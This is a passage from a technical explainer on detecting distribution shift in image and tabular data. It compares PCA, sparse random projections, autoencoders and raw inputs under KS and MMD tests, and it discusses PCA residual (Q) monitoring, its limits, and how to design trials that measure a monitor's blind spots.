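An overall average hides most of these differences. With 10,000 images, almost every method detected the last two shifts, which adds nearly 20 points to each method's average without helping to separate the methods. Much of the classifier outputs' overall lead came from small rotations, movements and zooms. They were worse than the average method at detecting weak noise, so their overall 79% is not a good reason to use them in a monitor that must detect a slightly noisy sensor.

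Some of the missed shifts were too small for any method to detect reliably. Removing 10% of the images from one of ten equally sized classes reduces that class from 10% of the sample to about 9.1%. With 1,000 images in each sample, even a test that used every image's true label would have about 11% power to detect this change. Its power would be close to 100% if half or all of the class were missing, so its average over the three cases would be about 70%. The untrained autoencoder's 30% should therefore be compared with 70% rather than 100%.

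Detection also depended on the share of images altered. In the 2018 version, MMD tests on the two autoencoders' codes detected 41% of shifts when a tenth of the images changed and 76% when all of them did. A hospital that replaces one of its ten scanners is closer to the first case.

In the 2018 graphs, raw pixels and autoencoders seemed well suited to adversarial changes on MNIST, which they detected with only 10% of the images altered. For medium rotations, movements and zooms on CIFAR-10, the classifier outputs did best, also detecting the shift with 10% of the images altered, while other methods needed a larger share. Neither PCA nor SRP stood out in either case.

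### One code length, small images and simulated shifts

Every reduction in the benchmark had 32 output dimensions, so we can't tell from the results how the ranking would change with more. Using the same size for every method makes the comparison fair, but an engineer can usually use more than 32 dimensions.

Small images may also have helped some of the methods. If noise is equal in every direction, a random projection to 32 numbers keeps about 4% of the signal from an MNIST image and 1% from a CIFAR-10 image. It would keep about 0.06% from a 224 × 224 X-ray. The untrained autoencoder would need more layers for an image of that size, and it is hard to predict from these results how a deeper random network would behave.

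Most of the shifts were artificial, but Rabanser and colleagues also found an unplanned one between MNIST's original training and test images, which researchers usually treat as two samples from the same distribution. Several of the most unusual-looking images showed the digit 6. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. The smallest p-value from KS tests on the raw pixels of the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Classifiers trained on MNIST do well on the test images despite this shift.

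They also tested a change of data source by comparing MNIST with USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Detecting this kind of shift is closer to a deployed monitor's task than detecting added noise. But again they published the results for each reduction only as graphs of p-values.

### The 2026 reproduction

In 2026, Pullu and colleagues reproduced part of the benchmark to check their own software before using it at Trendyol. They repeated the KS tests on raw pixels and after SRP, and the MMD test on raw pixels. They left out PCA and both autoencoders, so their work cannot confirm the untrained autoencoder's lead or PCA's weaker results.

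Averaged over sample sizes, their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the method. For the MMD test on 1,000 raw images, the difference was 0.7 points, which supports the 55% reported in the final version over the 18% reported in the first.

SRP's results were harder to reproduce. Its detection rate was about 14 percentage points below the published rate with both 10 and 1,000 images. Pullu and colleagues attribute the shortfall at 10 images to the small number of values that a KS p-value can take. With 10 images in each sample, the Bonferroni threshold for 32 tests requires a difference of at least 0.9 between the two cumulative distributions, so the test almost never detects a shift. Pullu and colleagues could not fully explain the shortfall at 1,000 images. A different draw of the random matrix may have contributed, since most pixels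 have no weight in any given output.

This discrepancy helps show how far to trust the published ranking. Two implementations of the same method differed by 14 points, the same as the gap between the best and worst of the four reductions in the original KS results.

#### Why raw pixels did well on noise

The reproduction also shows how the raw pixels gained some of their advantage. When noise affected every image, the median p-value of the KS tests on raw pixels fell below 0.05 with 50 images. This took 200 images when noise affected half of them and 10,000 when it affected a tenth. After SRP, even when every image was noisy, the median was still 0.071 with 1,000 images and fell below 0.05 only with 10,000.

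MNIST's black background probably explains much of the difference. Near the edge of a digit image, many pixels are exactly 0 in almost every reference image. Adding noise pushes about half of these values below 0, or leaves them at 0 if the software clips negative values. The largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is then about 0.5, however weak the noise is. By the approximate KS formula, 784 tests can detect a gap of 0.5 with about 42 images in each sample. If half of the images are noisy, the gap is 0.25 and the tests need about 170 images per sample. If a tenth are noisy, the gap is 0.05 and they need about 4,100. These estimates are consistent with the sample sizes at which Pullu and colleagues saw the median p-value fall below 0.05.

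PCA gives no weight to a pixel that never varies in the data it is fitted to, so it misses any later change in that pixel. Some of the 9 points by which PCA trailed the raw pixels in the original benchmark may therefore come from one dataset's black backgrounds. Photographs rarely have such constant pixels, but X-rays with black borders do.

#### Differences between the two datasets

A second reviewer of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues found it "a bit odd" to average results over MNIST and CIFAR-10. The reproduction supports this concern. With 1,000 target images, all three methods detected every MNIST shift that combined image changes with a change in the classes, but only about 60% of the same shifts on CIFAR-10.

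When some or all images of a class were removed, the MMD test on raw pixels detected the shift in 60% of comparisons on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. KS tests, with or without SRP, detected it in at most 27% and 13%. Removing a class changes many pixels together, each by a small amount, which suits a test that compares whole images. For the KS tests on raw pixels, the median p-value fell below 0.05 only with 10,000 images and at least half of the class missing.

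Adversarial changes were hardest to detect on CIFAR-10. Both kinds of KS test missed them in all 15 comparisons, and the MMD test detected them in one (7%), which is about what false alarms would produce. These changes leave the distribution of each pixel almost the same.

Even ordinary changes such as rotations, movements and zooms were hard to detect when they affected only a tenth of the images. No method's median p-value fell below 0.05 at any sample size, including 10,000 for the KS tests.

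Other recent papers sometimes choose one of these reductions without testing the alternatives on shifts. *CHASM* (2026), which detects when the relations between variables in a data stream change, uses PCA for inputs with many dimensions. It chooses PCA over random projection and other options because PCA takes little computation and works well across different kinds of data. But it gives the same principal components to every detector it compares, so its results don't show how the reductions rank.

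### PCA and SRP on tables of data

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt compared PCA and SRP on 21 tabular classification datasets with 5 to 370 columns. They did not test autoencoders. For each dataset, they fitted the reductions on 1,000 rows and drew reference and target samples of up to 2,000 rows each. They kept enough principal components to explain 80% of the variance, gave SRP the same number of outputs, and ran KS tests with the Bonferroni correction.

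The ten types of shift include several kinds of selection bias, in which some rows become less likely to enter the sample. The table gives the share of shifts detected with 1,000 rows.

| Shift | PCA | SRP | Raw columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the largest class removed | 6% | 9% | 11% |
| Only one minority class kept | 36% | 47% | 55% |
| Weak noise | 24% | 41% | 96% |
| Medium noise | 49% | 66% | 98% |
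| Adversarial changes, first method | 22% | 32% | 43% |
| Adversarial changes, second method | 33% | 53% | 77% |
| Rows far from the average made rarer | 38% | 20% | 20% |
| Rows with low values made rarer | 66% | 70% | 71% |
| Only rows close to the smallest class kept | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Some rows replaced by blends of other rows | 100% | 81% | 100% |

On average over the ten shifts, PCA detected 47% and SRP 49%. Despite the similar averages, SRP did better on noise, adversarial changes and changes in the classes, while PCA did better on three of the four kinds of selection bias.

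Not all of these differences are reliable. Detection rates varied widely between datasets, so if we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 17-point gap on weak noise is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the 26-point gap on keeping only rows close to the smallest class is about 2.6. Even for that second shift, the statistical test that Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt used to compare all six of their detectors lacked the power to place SRP clearly above or below the others.

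They also defined detection strictly, counting a shift as detected only if the average p-value of five runs was below the threshold. A single run with a p-value of 0.3 raises the average to at least 0.06, even if the other four p-values are close to zero. This lowers the detection rates of all the methods, especially those whose results vary between runs.

The raw columns did better overall than either reduction, and by a wider margin than in the image benchmark. With 2,000 rows, their overall accuracy was 75%, compared with 55% for PCA and 60% for SRP. This accuracy also counts whether each method correctly detected nothing when there was no shift. There is less reason to reduce tables of this size, because the Bonferroni correction for 20 columns lowers power only slightly and a KS test on each column can detect noise in that column directly.

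The way Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt prepared the data probably made PCA look worse. They filled in missing values and converted categories to numbers, but did not standardise the columns. A single column with large values, such as prices, can then explain more than 80% of the variance, and PCA discards almost everything else. SRP used the same small number of outputs, and any output that includes the price column consists mostly of price. Units don't affect KS tests on the raw columns, so the gap between raw columns and reductions might be much smaller on standardised data.

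PCA beat the raw columns on one shift, in which rows far from the average became rarer, shrinking the spread of many columns at once. A leading component can combine related changes in several columns, while each separate column test uses only one. PCA's detection rate was only 38%, with a standard error of about 9 points.

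## Can the discarded part of the input be monitored as well?

PCA can rebuild an approximate input x̂ from its K reduced numbers. Subtracting x̂ from the original input x leaves the residual, which contains everything the reduction dropped, so a monitor can test the residual too. Industrial engineers do this to watch plants that record hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flow rates. Tveten traces the use of PCA in process control back to 1957. The engineers fit PCA to measurements from normal operation and calculate two numbers for each new set of measurements:

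$$T^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{y_j^2}{\lambda_j}, \qquad Q = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2.$$

T², named after Hotelling like the two-sample test, measures how far the retained coordinates y_j are from their normal averages, relative to their normal variances λ_j. Q, the squared residual, is the squared distance from the input to the retained subspace.

MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, explain why T² on the leading components is not enough. It rises when a plant varies more than usual along those components, but a new kind of event can move the measurements out of the retained subspace, and only Q measures that movement. They advise against computing T² on all the components instead, because the trailing ones have tiny variances. Dividing by those variances would trigger alarms for slight deviations that have almost no effect on the product.

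In the earlier example of three independent variables, the two leading components miss the shift (0, 0, 2) completely. The residual is the third variable, which has variance 1, so Q normally averages 1. The shift raises that average to 1 + 2² = 5.

| Change | Average T² | Average Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Shift of (20, 0, 0) | 6 | 1 |
| Shift of (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 5 |
| Independent noise with variance 1 on every variable | 2.05 | 2 |

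To judge a single input, an engineer needs to know how large Q can get in normal operation. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979), in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, proposed tests for the residuals of one observation and of a group, assuming that the covariance matrix is known. Write θ_i for the sum of λ_jⁱ over the discarded components, and c for the normal quantile that matches the false-alarm rate (1.645 for 5%). Their limit for one observation is

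$$Q_{\text{limit}} = \theta_1\left[1 + \frac{c\sqrt{2\theta_2 h^2}}{\theta_1} + \frac{\theta_2 h(h-1)}{\theta_1^2}\right]^{1/h}, \qquad h = 1 - \frac{2\theta_1\theta_3}{3\theta_2^2}.$$

In the three-variable example, every θ is 1, so h = 1/3 and the limit is about 3.75. The exact value for Gaussian data is 3.84. Just over half of the inputs shifted by (0, 0, 2) exceed the limit.

Recent work still uses these statistics. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) calls T² and Q complementary and recommends using them together. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses PCA-based monitoring in a system of language-model agents that respond to faults in a simulated chemical plant.

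### Spikes in network traffic

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004), in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, used the squared residual Q to find sudden spikes in internet traffic between two points. They recorded the traffic on 49 links of Sprint's European network and 41 links of Abilene, a US research network, every ten minutes for a week at a time. Daily cycles dominated the total traffic and hid the spikes, but four principal components captured most of the cycles, so the spikes stood out in Q.

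To get a list of true spikes, they smoothed the traffic between each pair of points and looked for large departures from the smooth curve. With a limit meant to give a 0.1% false alarm rate, Q exceeded the limit at all 9 spikes in the first week of Sprint data and at one of the other 999 time points. In another Sprint week, it caught 7 of 11 spikes with no false alarms. On Abilene, it caught 5 of 6 with 10 false alarms.

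In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) found the method hard to tune. On a week of data from Abilene and from the European research network Geant, small changes in K, the number of components kept, could change the false-alarm rate by a factor of three or more. This is probably because too small a K leaves part of the normal daily cycle in the residual, while too large a K moves some of the anomalies out of it.

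They also found that PCA largely missed a short but drastic event on Geant, because the event was large enough to alter the components. This can happen whenever the fitting data contain the anomaly. Suppose 1,000 training inputs follow the three-variable example, but a fault sets the third variable to 200 in one of them. That input raises the variable's variance from 1 to about 41, which makes it the second component. The shift (0, 0, 2) then adds only about 0.1 to T² and nothing to Q. Without the fault, it would have added 4 to Q.

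### Testing samples of residuals

A shift monitor does not need a formula for the limit, because it can compare the residuals of two samples directly:

1. Fit the reduction and the reconstruction on training inputs.
2. Calculate Q for every input in a separate reference sample and in the target sample.
3. Run a KS test on the two sets of Q values.

The KS test makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It also combines evidence from many inputs, so it can detect a shift too small to push any single input over a limit. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation for a data-checking toolkit, describes a similar design in which a detector learns from reference data and gives a p-value for each new batch. One of the toolkit's detectors uses reconstruction error.

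With a trained autoencoder, the engineer keeps the decoder g as well as the encoder f and uses Q = ‖x − g(f(x))‖². An untrained autoencoder has no decoder, but an engineer could fit one to its codes. A sparse random projection has a natural linear reconstruction, but its residual is poorly suited to testing because it still contains about 99% of the input's noise. In the earlier example with ten very noisy directions, removing those ten with PCA leaves Q with a standard deviation of about 78, compared with about 13,000 after a random projection to 32 numbers.

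As in tests on the reduced data, the reference sample must be separate from the data used for fitting. The reason here is that a fitted model reconstructs its training data better than new data. If K strong components are fitted to n training inputs, the average Q is too low by a fraction of about K/n on those inputs and too high by about the same fraction on new ones. With 32 strong components, 2,000 training images and a variance of 1 in each of the other 3,040 directions, the average Q is about 2,990 for the training images and 3,090 for new ones. Comparing 200 of these training images with 200 new ones would almost certainly give a false alarm. Even with 50,000 training images, comparing 1,000 of them with 1,000 new ones would give a false alarm about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

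NannyML's *Multivariate Drift Detection*, the documentation of a monitoring library, describes a simpler rule for tabular data. The software standardises the columns, keeps enough components to explain 65% of the variance, and averages the unsquared distance ‖x − x̂‖ over each chunk of rows. It raises an alarm if a chunk's average is more than three standard deviations from the mean of the reference chunks. It fits PCA to the same reference data it uses to set these limits, which matters little for a table with few columns and many rows. The number of reference chunks can matter more, because with only ten the estimated limits are uncertain and the false-alarm rate is about 2%, instead of the 0.3% expected from three standard deviations.

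NannyML's example has two features whose correlation changes from positive to negative while each feature's distribution stays the same. Tests on single features detect nothing, but the reconstruction error clearly changes. If the features are standardised, PCA keeps one component and the correlation changes from 0.9 to −0.9, the average squared reconstruction error (Q) would rise from 0.1 to 1.9.

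Unusually small residuals can also indicate a shift. In the four-pixel patch from the discussion of PCA, keeping only the brightness component gives an average Q of 0.39. The slight blur from that example lowers it to about 0.25, because blur removes fine detail. A monitor with only an upper limit, like the one for network traffic, would not detect this drop. SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* calculates both an upper and a lower limit, and a KS test responds to changes in either direction.

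### What a single number misses

The residual of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and Q reduces them to one. A test on Q therefore cannot detect a change in the residual's direction that does not change its length. Suppose two discarded variables have variances of 4 and 1, and a technician swaps their cables. The sum of their squares has the same distribution as before, so a test on Q cannot detect the swap with any amount of data. Jaziri and colleagues' result that any single score misses some shifts in this way also applies to Q.

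Small local changes are a more common problem. If each of 3,040 discarded directions has a variance of 1, Q has a mean of 3,040 and a standard deviation of about 78. A shift of 1 in the mean of one pixel value raises the mean of Q by only about 1. To detect that shift with 80% power, a test on Q needs about 95,000 inputs in each sample, while a test on that pixel value needs about 16.

Splitting the residual into regions helps. An engineer can divide the image into 64 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and test the squared residual in each block with a Bonferroni correction. Each block contains 48 values, so its squared residual has a standard deviation of about 10, and the test needs about 3,400 inputs.

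Q also gives most weight to the discarded directions with the largest variance. In the four-pixel patch, adding noise with variance 0.01 to every pixel doubles the variance of the checkerboard component but raises the average Q only from 0.39 to 0.42. Detecting this change with Q takes more than 2,500 inputs in each sample, compared with about 65 for a test on the checkerboard's variance. Dividing each discarded coordinate by its standard deviation would even out the weights, but it would bring back the alarms over trivial deviations that MacGregor and Kourti wanted to avoid.

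### When an autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar inputs

Reconstruction error is useful only if the model reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that PCA and linear autoencoders can reconstruct some inputs perfectly, however far those inputs are from the training data. In the three-variable example, the input (200, 0, 0) is 20 standard deviations from the average, but Q is 0 because the input lies in the retained subspace.

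Nonlinear autoencoders can fail in the same way. Bouman and Heskes describe training data on a diagonal line, which a simple ReLU network can rebuild perfectly, but the network also rebuilds points on the line far beyond the data. They then trained small networks on artificial two-dimensional datasets and found low reconstruction errors outside the range of the data and in the gaps between clusters.

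*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) attributes the problem to ordinary training, which lowers the reconstruction error on normal data but does nothing to raise it elsewhere. The paper proposes training the network to learn the distribution of normal data, so that the error is low only where normal data are common. According to Bouman and Heskes, another remedy, adding a memory module to the network, can limit the problem but makes reconstructions much worse and training more complex.

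*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) replies to Bouman and Heskes that both failures they describe occur because the autoencoder can rebuild too broad a range of inputs. It also identifies the opposite failure, in which the autoencoder loses directions of variation that belong to only one part of the normal data. A detector may then treat some normal inputs as abnormal. A two-sample test is less vulnerable to this because those inputs have large errors in the reference sample too. They would trigger an alarm only if they became more or less common.

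*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, warns against reading reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal. A two-sample test doesn't require that interpretation because it only compares errors between samples.

Testing the code together with the error detects many of the shifts that the error alone misses. The input (200, 0, 0) has no residual, but its T² is 400. An input between two clusters may have an ordinary T², but its code is rare in the reference sample, and a two-sample test can detect many such codes. If an unfamiliar input has almost the same code as a normal one, and the decoder does not change abruptly between nearby codes, the decoder produces almost the same image for both. The unfamiliar input can then have a small error only if it resembles that image. Both tests can still miss small differences.

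### What does a second test cost?

With the Bonferroni correction, a monitor that tests both the code and the residual runs each test at a significance level of 0.025 instead of 0.05. The table shows the effect of this stricter level on a normal test of a mean, when only one of the two tests can detect the shift and that test would have 80% power if run alone at 0.05.

| Number of tests | Threshold for each | Power of the relevant test | Extra data needed for 80% power |
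|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | none |
| 2 | 0.025 | 71% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 62% | 42% |
| 8 | 0.00625 | 53% | 63% |

Whether the second test is worth adding depends on how many shifts appear only in the residual. Testing only the code detects 80% of the shifts in the code and, by chance, flags 5% of those confined to the residual. Running both tests at the 0.025 level detects about 72% of either kind, counting chance alarms from the other test. Two tests are better on average if more than about 11% of shifts appear only in the residual. If the samples are large enough for 99% power, the break-even point is about 1%, so a monitor with plenty of data should almost always test the residual.

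How the engineer divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the tests also matters. If the engineer adds one test on Q to 32 KS tests on the code and gives all 33 equal shares, the threshold for Q is only 0.0015. The engineer can instead give Q 0.025 and split the other 0.025 equally among the 32 coordinates. By the approximate KS formula, the test on Q then needs 39% less data than with equal shares, while each coordinate needs about 10% more than it would without Q.

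*Statistical Process Monitoring of Isolated and Persistent Defects in Complex Geometrical Shapes* (2023) uses a slightly looser correction for T² and Q that assumes the two are independent. It raises the threshold for each of two tests from 0.025 to 0.0253. The assumption can fail for images, because high contrast can increase both statistics at once, so the small gain is not worth the risk.

Yue and Qin's *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index* merges T² and the squared residual, Q, into a single index. One test on this index can use the full 5% significance level, and it suits faults that affect both parts moderately. If a fault affects only one part, normal variation in the other adds noise. Another option is an MMD test on the code and Q together, rescaled so that Q does not dominate the distances. This test can also detect a change in how the two are related,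 for example if the noisiest images used to be dark and are now bright.

Engineers can combine different reductions in the same way, as the chest X-ray detector did with autoencoder codes and classifier outputs. A second reduction helps most when it keeps something that the first one drops. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt combined tests on a classifier's outputs with tests on the raw columns, using the Bonferroni correction and a threshold adapted to each dataset. The combination found shifts that one or the other set of tests missed. It was the most accurate detector overall in their comparison, but only slightly more accurate than tests on the raw columns alone.

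### Measuring what a monitor misses

Formulas for Gaussian data can suggest a reduction, but an engineer can measure a monitor's blind spots directly by making known changes to normal inputs:

1. Split the normal inputs into separate sets for fitting, for reference samples and for target samples.
2. List the changes that matter, such as darker exposure, blur, noise, a small marker or a missing patient group, and choose several sizes of each.
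3. For each reduction and each value of K, draw a reference and a target sample of the size the monitor will use. Apply one change to the target sample and run the complete monitor, with its final thresholds.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times for each change, and also with no change, to measure the false-alarm rate.
5. Record the smallest size of each change that the monitor detects in, say, 80% of runs.
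6. Choose the reduction and K that detect the important changes at acceptable sizes, then confirm the result on inputs not used in the trial.

A detection rate of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 200 independent runs and about 7 points with 30. The error is larger if the runs reuse the same images, as they do in the benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues. Trials of random projections and untrained autoencoders should also include several draws of the weights.

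Lakhina and colleagues ran such a trial by adding an artificial spike to the traffic between each pair of points, at each time step of a day, and checking whether Q exceeded its limit. They used a large spike that an operator would want to detect and a smaller one that should not cause an alarm. The monitor detected 93% of the large spikes on Sprint and 90% on Abilene, but only 15% and 5% of the small ones.

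The time of day hardly affected detection, but spikes of the same size were harder to detect on routes that normally carried heavy traffic. Traffic on these routes varies more, so the leading components tend to follow it, and part of the spike falls in the retained subspace. Lakhina and colleagues kept four components throughout, so their trial did not show the sensitivity to this number that Ringberg and colleagues later found.

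Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also measured how much data each detector needed. They applied 19 shifts of different kinds and strengths and tested the detectors on each with 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 rows. A detector scored 5 if it found a shift with 10 rows, down to 1 if it needed 2,000, and 0 if it never found it. An engineer can use the same score to compare values of K. The amount of data needed matters because a detector that needs 2,000 images may take weeks to raise an alarm at a small hospital.

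Such trials test only the changes on the list. A reduction chosen because it detects simulated blur may miss a compression fault that nobody thought to simulate. Simulated changes can also be too simple, because a new scanner may alter sharpness, noise and contrast together, and may arrive along with a new group of patients. The trials also do not show which shifts will be common, so they cannot be used to estimate the share of future shifts that a monitor will catch. If a hospital has images from before and after an earlier scanner replacement, it could use them to test the monitor on a real change.
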